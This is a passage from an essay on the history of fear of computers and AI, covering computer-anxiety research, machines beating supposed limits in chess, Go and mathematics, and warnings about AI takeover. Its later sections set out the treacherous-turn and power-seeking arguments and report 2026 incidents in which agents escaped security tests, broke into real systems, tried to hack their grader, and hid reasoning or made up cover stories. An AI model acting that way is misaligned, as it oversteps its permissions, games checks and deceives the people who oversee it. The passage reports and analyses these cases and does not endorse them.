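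Chua, Chen and Wong (1999) reached a similar but more cautious conclusion in another meta-analysis, *Computer anxiety and its correlates*. They found that people with more computer experience were generally less anxious, but the strength of the relationship varied too much between studies for them to give a single figure. This was partly because the questionnaires, though reliable, were not compatible with one another. "Experience" is also a loose term that can mean owning a computer, having taken a course or having used one every day for years.

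Here too, the direction of cause is uncertain, because anxious people avoid practice. Experience can also worsen anxiety, for example when someone has to use a computer that keeps losing her work.

### Treating it

Rosen and Michelle Weil, a clinical psychologist, treated computerphobia much as therapists treat other phobias. Rosen, Sears and Weil (1993), in *Treating technophobia*, evaluated a five-week programme for students taking a course that required computer use. The programme offered two individual treatments and one group treatment, to suit different kinds of computerphobia. The 162 students who began at least one treatment became less anxious and came to think about computers more positively. The treatments worked about equally well.

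The most useful evidence on whether experience alone would have done as much comes from a comparison with similar, untreated students who had taken ordinary ten-week courses involving computers. The treated students improved more in five weeks than the others did in ten, both in anxiety and in knowledge of computers. They were also less likely to drop out of their computer course. Six months later, the researchers examined 41 of the students and found that they had kept their gains, were using computers much more and had learned a lot more about them. Half said they would now consider a career involving computers.

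These results are impressive, but the programme may not have caused all of the improvement. People often seek help when they feel worst, and many would feel better a few weeks later without it. The students who dropped out were more anxious than those who stayed, which makes the average result look better. The six-month figures cover only a quarter of those who began, and students who were doing well may have been easier to find. If the comparison students were less anxious at the start, they also had less room to improve.

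Two small British studies later found much the same. *An evaluation of two clinically derived treatments for technophobia* (2006) describes a ten-week programme of desensitisation, in which people face what they fear in gradual steps. It reduced the anxiety of eight anxious people to about the level of eight others who had not been anxious to begin with. In the other study, nine anxious people had a single treatment session and 21 had none. Over an academic year, anxiety fell three times as much in the treated group. The untreated people apparently also became somewhat calmer, so time and ordinary use may have helped a little. The exact ratio is uncertain because only nine people were treated.

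This work gives the deficit model less support than it seems to. Computer anxiety is very treatable, and the people who recovered from it did learn more about computers. But the treatments were psychological, and they reduced anxiety more than courses that involved using computers did. For at least some of these students, becoming less anxious may have made the learning possible.

### Ease of use and trust

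Chua and colleagues defined computer anxiety as an emotional reaction to using a computer or expecting to use one, and distinguished it from negative beliefs about computers in general. This definition suited therapists, who needed to know whether a student could use a computer to do her assignment. The anxiety scores were therefore not intended to measure whether people expected machines to take their jobs or rule them.

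People can be at ease with a particular computer and still distrust computers in general. When the University of New England's library replaced its card and microfiche records with a computer catalogue in 1984, Noble and O'Connor asked users about both the catalogue and computers in general. Of the 271 people who gave usable answers, almost 96% accepted the catalogue, but they differed widely in how much they distrusted computers, as measured by statements such as "Computers have their own minds, which the user is powerless to alter." The most distrustful said they were only slightly less likely to use the catalogue again. The questionnaire ran on the catalogue terminals, so anyone too nervous to touch one could not answer. That makes the acceptance figure too high, but it strengthens the finding about distrust, because everyone who expressed it was willing to use the machine.

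Some researchers did ask about control. For *A study of attitudes about computers among faculty of three community colleges*, Agnir (1989) surveyed 159 teachers in western Massachusetts in December 1984. His survey included the statements that humans will always be in control of computers and that they no longer completely control them. He found that teachers with more exposure to computers tended to have better attitudes towards them, and in later interviews some humanities teachers said that buying a computer had helped to change their minds. But he compared the more and less experienced teachers on their general attitude towards computers and their eagerness to teach with them. A teacher could have come to like computers more, and so raised her general score, without changing her mind about who would be in control.

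Rosen and his colleagues likewise measured anxiety, attitudes and thoughts about computers, and did not report whether their clients became less afraid of a takeover. There is little reason to expect that five weeks of desensitisation would have reduced that fear, which need not come from anxiety about using computers. Wiener had worked on computing since the 1940s and Weizenbaum programmed computers for a living, and neither man's warnings came from such anxiety.

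## How the supposed limits of machines held up, 1997–2026

Computers started to beat chess grandmasters while psychologists were treating people who were afraid to touch a computer. Chess was the first of several abilities that many people had expected machines to lack for a very long time, if not forever, and Go, fluent language and original mathematics came later.

### Chess

In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won. In 1984 a panel of experts still could not agree whether a computer would ever defeat the best human player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. In January 1988 someone asked the world champion, Garry Kasparov, whether a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000. "No way," he replied, and offered to advise any grandmaster who was having difficulties. Ten months later a machine called Deep Thought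 beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen (Scientific American, 1990).

IBM then developed a stronger machine, Deep Blue. In its first game against Kasparov, in February 1996, it gave up a pawn with no forced way to win it back. Kasparov called this "a wonderful and extremely human move" in Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*. He lost that game but won the match. On 11 May 1997 he lost the rematch by two games to one, with three draws. His defeat came forty years after Herbert Simon predicted, in 1957, that a computer would be champion within ten years.

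Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, scored the outcome of each line of play, and chose the move with the best result. Kasparov could examine perhaps three positions a second. The Washington Examiner's *Be Afraid* (1997), a column published two weeks after the match, explains why the second game unsettled him. He had steered it into a closed position, with the pieces locked together and little to calculate, because computers usually played such positions aimlessly. Deep Blue slowly built an advantage and won. One of its programmers said the team had not tried to imitate human thought.

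### Go and language

Deep Blue's method would not have worked for Go, which has far too many possible moves. Strong Go players also rely on a feel for shape that they cannot fully explain, the kind of know-how that Dreyfus said nobody could write down as rules. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo did not need such rules, because its neural networks learned from records of human games and then from playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. Commentators at first thought its 37th move in the second game was a mistake, but the move helped AlphaGo win.

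Chatbots that used language fluently reached the public when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Seymour Papert had once needed a page of instructions to convey that Mary did not eat her little lamb, but a chatbot needs none. It can also hold the conversation about "a summer's day" that Turing invented for his sonnet-writing machine. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote in *LLMs and self-referentiality* that, by September 2026, AI systems outperformed most people at most intellectual tasks "well-defined enough to judge". The physicist Roger Penrose, who used Gödel's theorem against AI much as Lucas had, thought that no program could capture something essential about self-reference. Aaronson noted that nobody had needed to build in the ability to reason about oneself. The systems learned to discuss themselves, and Gödel's theorem, as a by-product of training.

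### Mathematics

Original mathematics remained a human activity for decades after computers took over arithmetic. On 12 August 2026, Howlett's Scientific American article *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that Claude, Anthropic's AI system, could not prove the Riemann hypothesis but had made significant progress on a related problem. The article was right, and a proof was announced 100 days later.

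Before that, on 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to another famous problem, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a blog post from the following day, notes that OpenAI had set out its results in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is roughly the claim that prime numbers never stray far from their expected average pattern. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes his account of the work. Alpöge thought of combining two techniques that worked in a simpler setting, and he found the right place to try them. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." Claude suggested controlling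 a count of the primes up to some number X by linking together √X copies of a construction called a theta lift, which would mean a thousand copies for primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians.

Golden (2026), in *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, reported for the Associated Press that the announcement came a day after Anthropic's record stock market debut. The timing might have been a reason for suspicion, but nobody had to take Alpöge's word, because he released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Several independent checking programs had accepted it, including two that have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for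 the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that one program checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

Few people had predicted this. According to Mowshowitz, the forecast on Metaculus a week earlier was still about 2035. Claude, when asked, gave such an effort a 0.05% chance of succeeding within 40 days.

The proof also bears on Lovelace's objection that machines originate nothing. People supplied the rules of logic, much existing mathematics and Alpöge's opening ideas, but they could not have supplied the proof, because nobody had one yet.

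### When an ability stops counting as thinking

After Deep Blue won, many people decided that chess had never required thought. Time's *How Hard Is Chess* made this argument by comparing chess to arithmetic. People need their minds to do arithmetic, but when a calculator does it, they conclude that "arithmetic can be done without a mind," not that the calculator has one. On this view, Deep Blue had no more mind than a flowerpot. A columnist in Westword, a Denver newspaper, called it "a glorified washer-dryer".

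Kasparov sensed a new kind of intelligence in 1996, but he later wrote in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, published in The New York Review of Books, that Deep Blue was only as intelligent as a programmable alarm clock. He added that this did not make him feel any better about losing to the $10 million machine.

This habit is often called the AI effect. It comes from three statements that cannot all be true: playing chess well requires thought, Deep Blue plays chess well, and Deep Blue does not think. A few people rejected the third. Monroe Newborn, who had written an early chess program, argued that such programs do think, according to Stanford University, which invited him to a symposium that October. Most people rejected the first, which is just as logical. But someone who does this every time a machine succeeds can always say that machines cannot do anything that requires thought,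 so the claim does not help predict what machines will do next.

In fairness, people do learn from each case what an ability requires. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, written after the 1996 match, the computer scientist Davis pointed out how little Deep Blue knew about chess. It had no way to state what checkmate is, or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. All it could do was "generate a next move of extraordinary quality". Before computers, nobody had met a player who could do only that, so it was reasonable to think that great chess required a capable mind. People learned from Deep Blue that chess can be played at that level without one.

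Davis's lesson about machines has lasted less well. He thought Kasparov had won in 1996 by stepping back from the game, seeing where Deep Blue was weak and exploiting it. A reasoner who can do this, he concluded, has immeasurably greater powers than one who cannot. Kasparov tried the same thing in the second game of 1997 and lost. An ordinary chatbot can now answer Davis's questions about checkmate and bishops, so the gap he described was a limit of Deep Blue rather than of computers in general.

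Mathematicians could now say that their subject was always about understanding, and that a proof nobody can follow is only part of it. Many of them had already objected on these grounds in 1976, when two colleagues used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map.

### Hofstadter's change of mind

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter spent years revising his view of what machines could not do, and then stopped. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he predicted that no chess program would be able to beat everyone. He thought a program that good would have to be generally intelligent, and might reply to an invitation to play, "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry."

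In February 1996, after Deep Blue had won a single game from Kasparov, Hofstadter said, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He thought music and literature were different because they required a soul. Hofstadter studied AI to understand people, so in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, an excerpt from a 2013 magazine profile, he asks "so what?" of Deep Blue's chess, from which he learned nothing about how Kasparov sees a board.

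In *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, a partial transcript of an interview posted in June 2023, Hofstadter recalled that when he first encountered computers, around 1960, a single typing error would ruin a program. He concluded that a machine with anything like a human mind was hundreds of years away. But Deep Blue, the Go programs, machine translation, sensible answers to hard questions and even poetry each came sooner than he expected. He now thought machines might soon be far more intelligent than people, perhaps in five years or perhaps in twenty. He found this "terrifying" and said, "I think about it practically all the time, every single day."

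He mostly described a fear of being surpassed. He said the systems made him feel "extremely inferior", and that people might come to understand them as little as cockroaches understand people. He was less sure about takeover, but thought it "certainly conceivable" that the systems would destroy humanity.

Ignorance explains very little of Hofstadter's fear. He knew exactly how the computers of 1960 worked, and that knowledge had kept him calm. He became afraid as he learned what later machines could do. He was shocked partly because he had not believed that a network whose signals travel in only one direction could produce deep thinking. His case is a counterexample to the idea that more knowledge always means less fear.

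This is only one story, and it became known because a famous sceptic had changed his mind. An expert who looked at the same systems and stayed calm would not have made news. Hofstadter also fits Turing's guess about who would mind most, because he had spent his career on how deep and intricate the human mind is. Even so, he did not think the machines had everything people have. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023) quotes him warning against trusting systems that have "never had a single experience in the real world outside of text".

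### Performance, feeling and control

By the end of 2026, machines had done many things that people had claimed they could not do, but this did not show that any machine felt, wanted or was conscious of anything. Jefferson had asked for a machine to write a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and a good sonnet alone does not show that the machine felt any. Even when a machine produces a proof that passes checking, Searle may still be right that programs understand nothing, Eiseley that machines do not ache, and Rosenblatt that they have no desires.

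People often mixed claims about machines' inner life with predictions about what machines could do. When Hofstadter said in 1996 that literature requires a soul, he was turning a belief about inner life into a prediction about what computers would write. The prediction was wrong for competent verse, and people still disagree about great literature. The quality of computers' writing does not show whether his belief about souls was right.

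People who are reassured by what machines can't do stay reassured only until the machines improve, and nobody knows how long that will take. For anyone who took comfort in August 2026 from Claude's failure to prove the Riemann hypothesis, it took about three months. The belief that machines can't feel can reassure people indefinitely, but it never addressed the fear of losing control, because the machine in Wiener's argument does its damage without feeling anything.

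The column *Be Afraid* called the appeal to feeling the sceptics' "final fallback". It argued that if they were right, and machines could surpass people in logic but never feel pain, guilt or joy, such creatures would be "the most terrifying of all". This goes too far, because a machine that lacks guilt, such as a calculator, does not therefore wish to do harm. But a machine's lack of feeling is not reassuring either, since feeling is part of what restrains powerful people.

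The column's better evidence was a remark by Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's creators, about a particular move. He said that studying what the program had searched might suggest reasons for the move, but "you can never know for sure exactly why it did what it did." The Riemann proof is far harder to follow than a chess move, yet people can rely on it because they could close Wiener's gap between what they ask for and what they want. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement, and the checkers worked on an inert copy, out of reach of any malicious code. The safety came from this checking and did not depend on the machine being weak or unfeeling. The same method can't yet be used for a goal such as "a good outcome of the war", because nobody knows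 how to state it in Lean.

### What people can still do better

The strongest argument that people keep important advantages starts from Aaronson's qualification that the tasks be well defined enough to judge. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, made a similar qualification in his alarmed response to the Riemann proof. He expected its methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Much valuable work has no such test, including judging whether a question deserves ten years of someone's life or whether an explanation makes things clear.

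The proof supports this case. Alpöge chose the direction, and Claude showed its great strength near the end. Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) reports that Alpöge also tried to produce a readable version, but it passed 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes how hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear a human colleague talk about the result. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) compares the proof to AlphaGo's 37th move and thinks AI has overtaken people in arguably the hardest kind of mental work. He expects the job of a mathematician to change, since producing new proofs may no longer be what limits the subject. In Nautilus' *Science After Super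 Intelligence* (2026), Christopher Kempes and David Krakauer go further and say that scientists have more to do than ever.

Some experts think the human advantage lies in the nature of human thought. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) why AI does not reason as people do, and calls for better ways of measuring what it can do. A test designed for people may mislead when a machine reaches the answers in a different way. Most of the five experts whom the magazine Undark interviewed in September 2026 also held that human and machine intelligence are fundamentally different. The linguist Emily Bender said that people attach meaning to words. Downes (2026), in *What Does the 'I' in AI Really Mean?*, objects that the experts never say how people do this, and suspects that they don't know. Even if the experts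 are right, a difference is not always an advantage, since Deep Blue played nothing like Kasparov and still beat him.

There is good evidence that in late 2026 people still contributed direction, judgement and explanation to the most advanced work. The evidence that they will continue to do so is much weaker, because these supposed limits of machines, like the earlier ones, concern performance, which can improve. For example, a system that writes 17 million lines of correct mathematics may also learn to explain it clearly in 50 pages.

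Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, told the Associated Press that he did not yet understand the proof. He said a computer checks proofs much more strictly than he does, so he would very probably be satisfied in the end, "But I have to do the work." However good machines become, they cannot do that work for him, because he wants to understand the proof himself. It is unclear whether a university will pay him to do it.

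## Warnings from scientists and AI companies, 2000–2026

In 1950 the people who built computers reassured the public, and most of the warnings came from Norbert Wiener. By 2023 the heads of three leading AI companies had warned that AI might cause human extinction. Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had become frightened much earlier than most builders.

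### Joy's unease

Bill Joy had helped to write a widely used operating system and to design three microprocessors. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for Wired, Joy (2000) traced his unease to a conversation in a hotel bar in autumn 1998. The inventor Ray Kurzweil said that people were going to become robots or merge with them. John Searle, the philosopher known for the Chinese room argument, answered that this couldn't happen because robots couldn't be conscious. Searle's answer did not reassure Joy, who had thought of intelligent robots as science fiction until Kurzweil, whom he respected, told him they were close.

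Kurzweil gave Joy part of a forthcoming book. The passage that troubled Joy most argued that people would let machines make more and more decisions because the machines made better ones. Eventually society would become too complicated for people to run, and turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". Machines would gain power this way without people deliberately handing it over or the machines revolting. Readers learn on the next page that the passage was written by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy began showing friends the passage and watching them find out who wrote it. He considered Kaczynski criminally insane, but saw some merit in the reasoning and felt he had to confront it.

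Joy worried most about things that can copy themselves. He grouped robots with engineered organisms and microscopic machines, and wrote that a bomb blows up only once, "but one bot can become many". The comparison fits a virus better than a robot, which needs metal, electricity and a factory to copy itself.

Joy's technical knowledge first reduced his fear and later increased it. For most of his career it had kept him calm, because the software he worked on was fragile and plainly couldn't think. Once he expected computers to be a million times more powerful by 2030, the same experience alarmed him, because he had struggled for decades to make software reliable and had learned that people "tend to overestimate our design abilities".

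Joy proposed that people give up developing the most dangerous technologies, as the United States had given up biological weapons. But few companies had wanted to sell those weapons, and Joy admitted that a ban on commercial technology would be much harder to verify. In July, Karin (2000), who directed an American supercomputing partnership, wrote that the article was "getting a lot of buzz". Joy's colleagues were less excited, and some told him that experts had written about all this before. The computer designer Danny Hillis said the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them, which was probably right but didn't mean the changes would be harmless.

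### Hawking and Bostrom

In December 2014 the BBC asked the physicist Stephen Hawking about his new speech software, which learned how he thought and suggested words. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* reports his reply that "full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race." Like I. J. Good, he expected such a machine to redesign itself faster and faster, and he thought that people, who evolve slowly, could not compete.

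The BBC also asked Rollo Carpenter, who had created the chatbot Cleverbot. He was more optimistic than Hawking and believed people would stay in charge of the technology "for a decently long time". But he also said that nobody could know whether a machine cleverer than people would help them, ignore them or conceivably destroy them.

Hawking did not explain why a machine that outpaced people would harm them. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had tried to that summer in *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom argued that a machine could be extremely intelligent and have almost any goal, even one as pointless as making paperclips. Whatever the goal, the machine would usually try to stay switched on and acquire resources, because doing so helps achieve almost any goal, an idea known as instrumental convergence. It might also behave well while it was weak, to avoid being corrected or shut down,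 and then start misbehaving once people could no longer stop it. Bostrom called this change a "treacherous turn".

### Hinton and the 2023 statement

Geoffrey Hinton had worked on neural networks since 1972, when few researchers believed in them. In 2012 he and two students built one that learned to recognise objects in photographs, and Google paid $44 million for their company. In May 2023 he left Google so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. Metz (2023) reports in *‘The godfather of AI’ leaves Google and warns of danger ahead* that part of Hinton regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it.

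Hinton long thought that neural networks handled language worse than people do. He changed his mind in 2022, when companies trained much larger networks, and began to suspect that what happened inside them was in some ways better than what happens in a brain. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*, he had once expected machines to take up to 50 years to outsmart people, but now tentatively guessed 5 to 20. Asked whether AI could wipe out humanity, he said it was "not inconceivable".

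Hinton became afraid as he learned more, as did Douglas Hofstadter, who described a similar change of mind a few weeks later. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton for work on the same technology, but he expected intelligent machines to bring "a new renaissance for humanity". Their disagreement did not come from a lack of technical knowledge on either side.

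On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people working in AI signed it, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, along with Hinton and the researchers who wrote the standard AI textbook, and notes that no leader of Meta had signed.

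The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that its one sentence was meant to show publicly how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. It did that well, partly because it left out everything they disagreed about. It doesn't say how likely extinction is, when or how it would happen, or what policy to adopt, so someone who put the risk at 1% and someone who put it at 50% could both sign it.

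### The argument in steps

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, supplies the account that the statement left out. Its title refers to superintelligence built with anything like present methods. Combined with Bostrom's points, the case runs as follows:

1. Companies are building AI systems that pursue goals over many steps, because such systems are more useful than ones that only answer questions.
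2. Nobody can yet reliably give these systems the goals they want them to have, or check which goals they have ended up with.
3. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power, and harder to achieve after being switched off or altered.
4. A system far better than people at planning, science and persuasion would get its way where its goals conflicted with theirs.
5. Such a system could therefore displace or destroy people without hating them, as builders destroy an anthill that is in the way.

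For the second step, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that engineers grow modern AI more than they design it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system's behaviour scores well, and quite different goals can produce the same good behaviour during training. They compare this with evolution, which "trained" humans to pass on their genes but produced creatures who like sex and sweetness, and who later invented contraceptives and calorie-free sweeteners. For the fourth step, they use chess as an example. A beginner playing a strong program can't predict its moves, but can predict that it will win.

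Wiener had already explained how a machine could do terrible damage by following a badly written rule. The modern argument is that even a perfect rule would not be enough, because the system may learn something else from its training. Wiener's machine also had only the power that people gave it, whereas instrumental convergence gives a machine a reason to seek more power and resist correction. Turing had not given such a reason when he predicted that machines would take control. If a system can tell when people are testing it, its good behaviour in tests is poor evidence of how it will behave later.

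The argument is a good reason to worry, but it does not support the certainty in the book's title. The third step is about what would be useful to a machine, and a system with a modest task and an hour to finish it would gain little from taking over the world. The fourth step relies heavily on chess, where both players start with equal forces and nothing is hidden. A superintelligence that began without factories or an army would have to obtain them in a world full of people, though it could get some of those people to help by paying or deceiving them.

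Moderate doubts about single steps also add up. Someone who gives each of the first four steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier steps hold, should give the conclusion about a 41% chance. At 95% per step, the conclusion's chance is about 81%, and at 50% it is about 6%. Two people can therefore find every step plausible and still disagree widely about the danger.

### Whether clever machines would want power

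LeCun told MIT Technology Review in 2023 that he completely disagreed that "machines will dominate humans simply because they are smarter". He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador had argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that people and other social animals want to dominate because that desire helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. Machines have no such ancestors, they argued, so they won't have the desire unless someone builds it in. The psychologist Steven Pinker also argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that people who fear a takeover confuse intelligence with motivation, since someone can be very intelligent without wanting power.

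Bostrom agrees that intelligence does not bring any particular desire, and he begins by arguing this himself. He then claims that power is useful to a system whatever its goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is off. LeCun and Pinker have a good answer to the fear that machines will rebel out of pride, but it doesn't address the concern that machines could seek power as a means to other goals.

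LeCun had a better reply to Russell's robot, which was that no sensible engineer would give a powerful machine such a bare goal without safeguards. This accepts the third step and rejects the second, because it assumes that engineers know how to make the safeguards part of the system's goals. Pinker also thought that a machine clever enough to take over the world would be clever enough to understand what people had meant. It probably would be, but it could understand a purpose without sharing it, just as people who use contraceptives usually know that sex evolved for reproduction but have it for other reasons.

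### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI will transform the economy but expect this to take decades, as it did with electricity. Factory owners who bought electric motors gained little until they had rebuilt their factories and retrained their workers. Inventing a method, turning it into a product and getting people to rely on it are separate stages, and the last takes longest where mistakes are dangerous.

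Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can control an AI system even if it has the wrong goals. Companies already get useful work from unreliable machines and untrustworthy employees by limiting what they can access, watching what they do and keeping a way to stop them. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone would give an AI system an important job, however capable it was, before it had proved reliable in less important ones.

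This reply is the most useful because it would still hold if AI became far better than people at reasoning, but it has two weaknesses. First, a company that expects its competitors to loosen their limits has a reason to loosen its own. Second, proof that a system is reliable in small jobs means less if the system can recognise a test. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that regulators and customers will punish carelessness. That is plausible for cars and medicines, but less obviously true of AI companies' own laboratories, where the most capable systems work before any customer sees them.

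### Who gains from the warnings

AI companies may now have a commercial reason to frighten people, whereas IBM in 1950 had one to reassure them. Warning that a product could end the world implies that it is powerful, and established companies can afford to comply with safety rules that would keep smaller competitors out. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, wrote that Anthropic's marketing department "is called 'existential risk.'" He thought that slowing AI at the frontier "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat".

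The conflict of interest is a good reason to distrust what a company says about the safety of its own models or what the law should require. But it can't explain where the argument came from, because Wiener, Good and Bostrom had no AI to sell, and Hinton quit his job at Google before warning the public. Companies that oppose a slowdown have money at stake too. Readers can also check an executive's reasoning for themselves, as Joy did with an argument written by a murderer.

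A harder question for the executives is why they keep building something they think might kill everyone. They usually answer that others would build it anyway, which Hinton called the "normal excuse". They may be right, but every competing company can give the same answer.

Other critics said talk of extinction distracted people from harm AI was already doing. In March 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues raised this objection to an open letter asking companies to pause training the largest models. They wanted attention on exploited workers, biased systems and the concentration of power. The Center for AI Safety replied in its press release that people must deal with both kinds of risk. Hoes and Gilardi tested the critics' claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 people, reading about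 catastrophic risks raised concern about them without lowering concern about immediate harms. The critics could still be right that talk of extinction diverts politicians' time and research money, which are more limited than a survey respondent's concern.

### Models that broke into real systems

In July 2026 an agent running on OpenAI's models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Headlines, including the Associated Press's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026), said the models had gone rogue. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, Stokel-Walker (2026) quotes the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward, who disagreed: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Woodward said the agent cheated to get out of the problem.

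Amodei (2026) described more alarming behavior than Woodward did. Writing about a competitor in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and citing a later investigation by the evaluation group METR, he said that a swarm of agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the program that graded them. Woodward's description is also worrying, since a machine that does what it was asked by means nobody wanted is what Wiener feared.

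In four similar incidents at Anthropic, Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a setup error had given them access. One model attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. Another stopped when it identified its environment as real. A third, Claude Mythos 5, published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed.

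In July Anthropic said that these were closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly wrote that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that judgement and admitted it had relied too much on Claude's stated beliefs. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue.

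These cases support the first two steps of the takeover argument. The models pursued goals for hours in ways their makers did not want, and Anthropic had not foreseen misbehaviour this serious from its testing before release. One of its monitoring systems would have missed the worst case because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. Mythos 5 also provided a small example of the third step when it looked for money to pay for a phone number it needed to open an account.

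The incidents are much weaker evidence for the rest. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no attempt to hide anything and no cooperation between models. It also said the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly say that ordinary precautions would have been enough. But their approach depends on people taking those precautions, and two of the leading AI companies had failed to take them.

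### The argument about slowing down

Amodei published his essay in September 2026, days after an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone by 2030. According to Trent, Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment research, publicly agreed and put the chance above 10% within ten years. Amodei wrote that AI had begun speeding up its own development. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. He proposed that companies let independent evaluators work inside them, democratic countries coordinate on speed limits on AI development, and governments then seek a global agreement.

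Amodei thought the pause that others had called for in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach anyone much about the danger. He compared studying them to studying human psychology with experiments on bacteria. The comparison helps explain why he and other builders became more alarmed as their products improved. It also implies that companies had to build dangerous models before they could learn how to make them safe. He still opposes a complete halt, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that it is infeasible and would risk letting authoritarian states develop more powerful AI first.

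Altman supported a slower pace, and OpenAI also agreed to admit evaluators. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown.

Some employees wanted to go further than their chief executives. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 24 November that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest models could be released safely. Some said that training of new models should stop. Her sources said that trial-and-error training rewards models for cheating well, and that the most advanced models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or made up a cover story. The more than two dozen people she spoke to know the technology as well as anyone, but frightened employees are more likely to talk to a reporter. OpenAI replied that new safety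 requirements might slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company.

### Giving control away

The next day Axios reported a different worry, that people might give up control willingly. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, wrote that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She quoted Amodei's remark in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society.

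Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he distinguished between letting AI govern society and letting it finish a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control while building the same products as everyone else. Axios stood by its report. Altman had called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea".

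Amodei's distinction is clear for cars, since a self-driving car doesn't take away anyone's vote. It is less clear for deciding who gets a loan, which patient a hospital treats first or which suspect the police watch. Each of these is a task, but a society that delegated all of them to machines would have delegated much of its government. Kaczynski described this kind of drift, which could happen even without a misaligned machine. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science well enough to know what is happening. If he is right, people could keep the formal power to overrule machines but not know when to use it.

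### Presidents, priests and prime ministers

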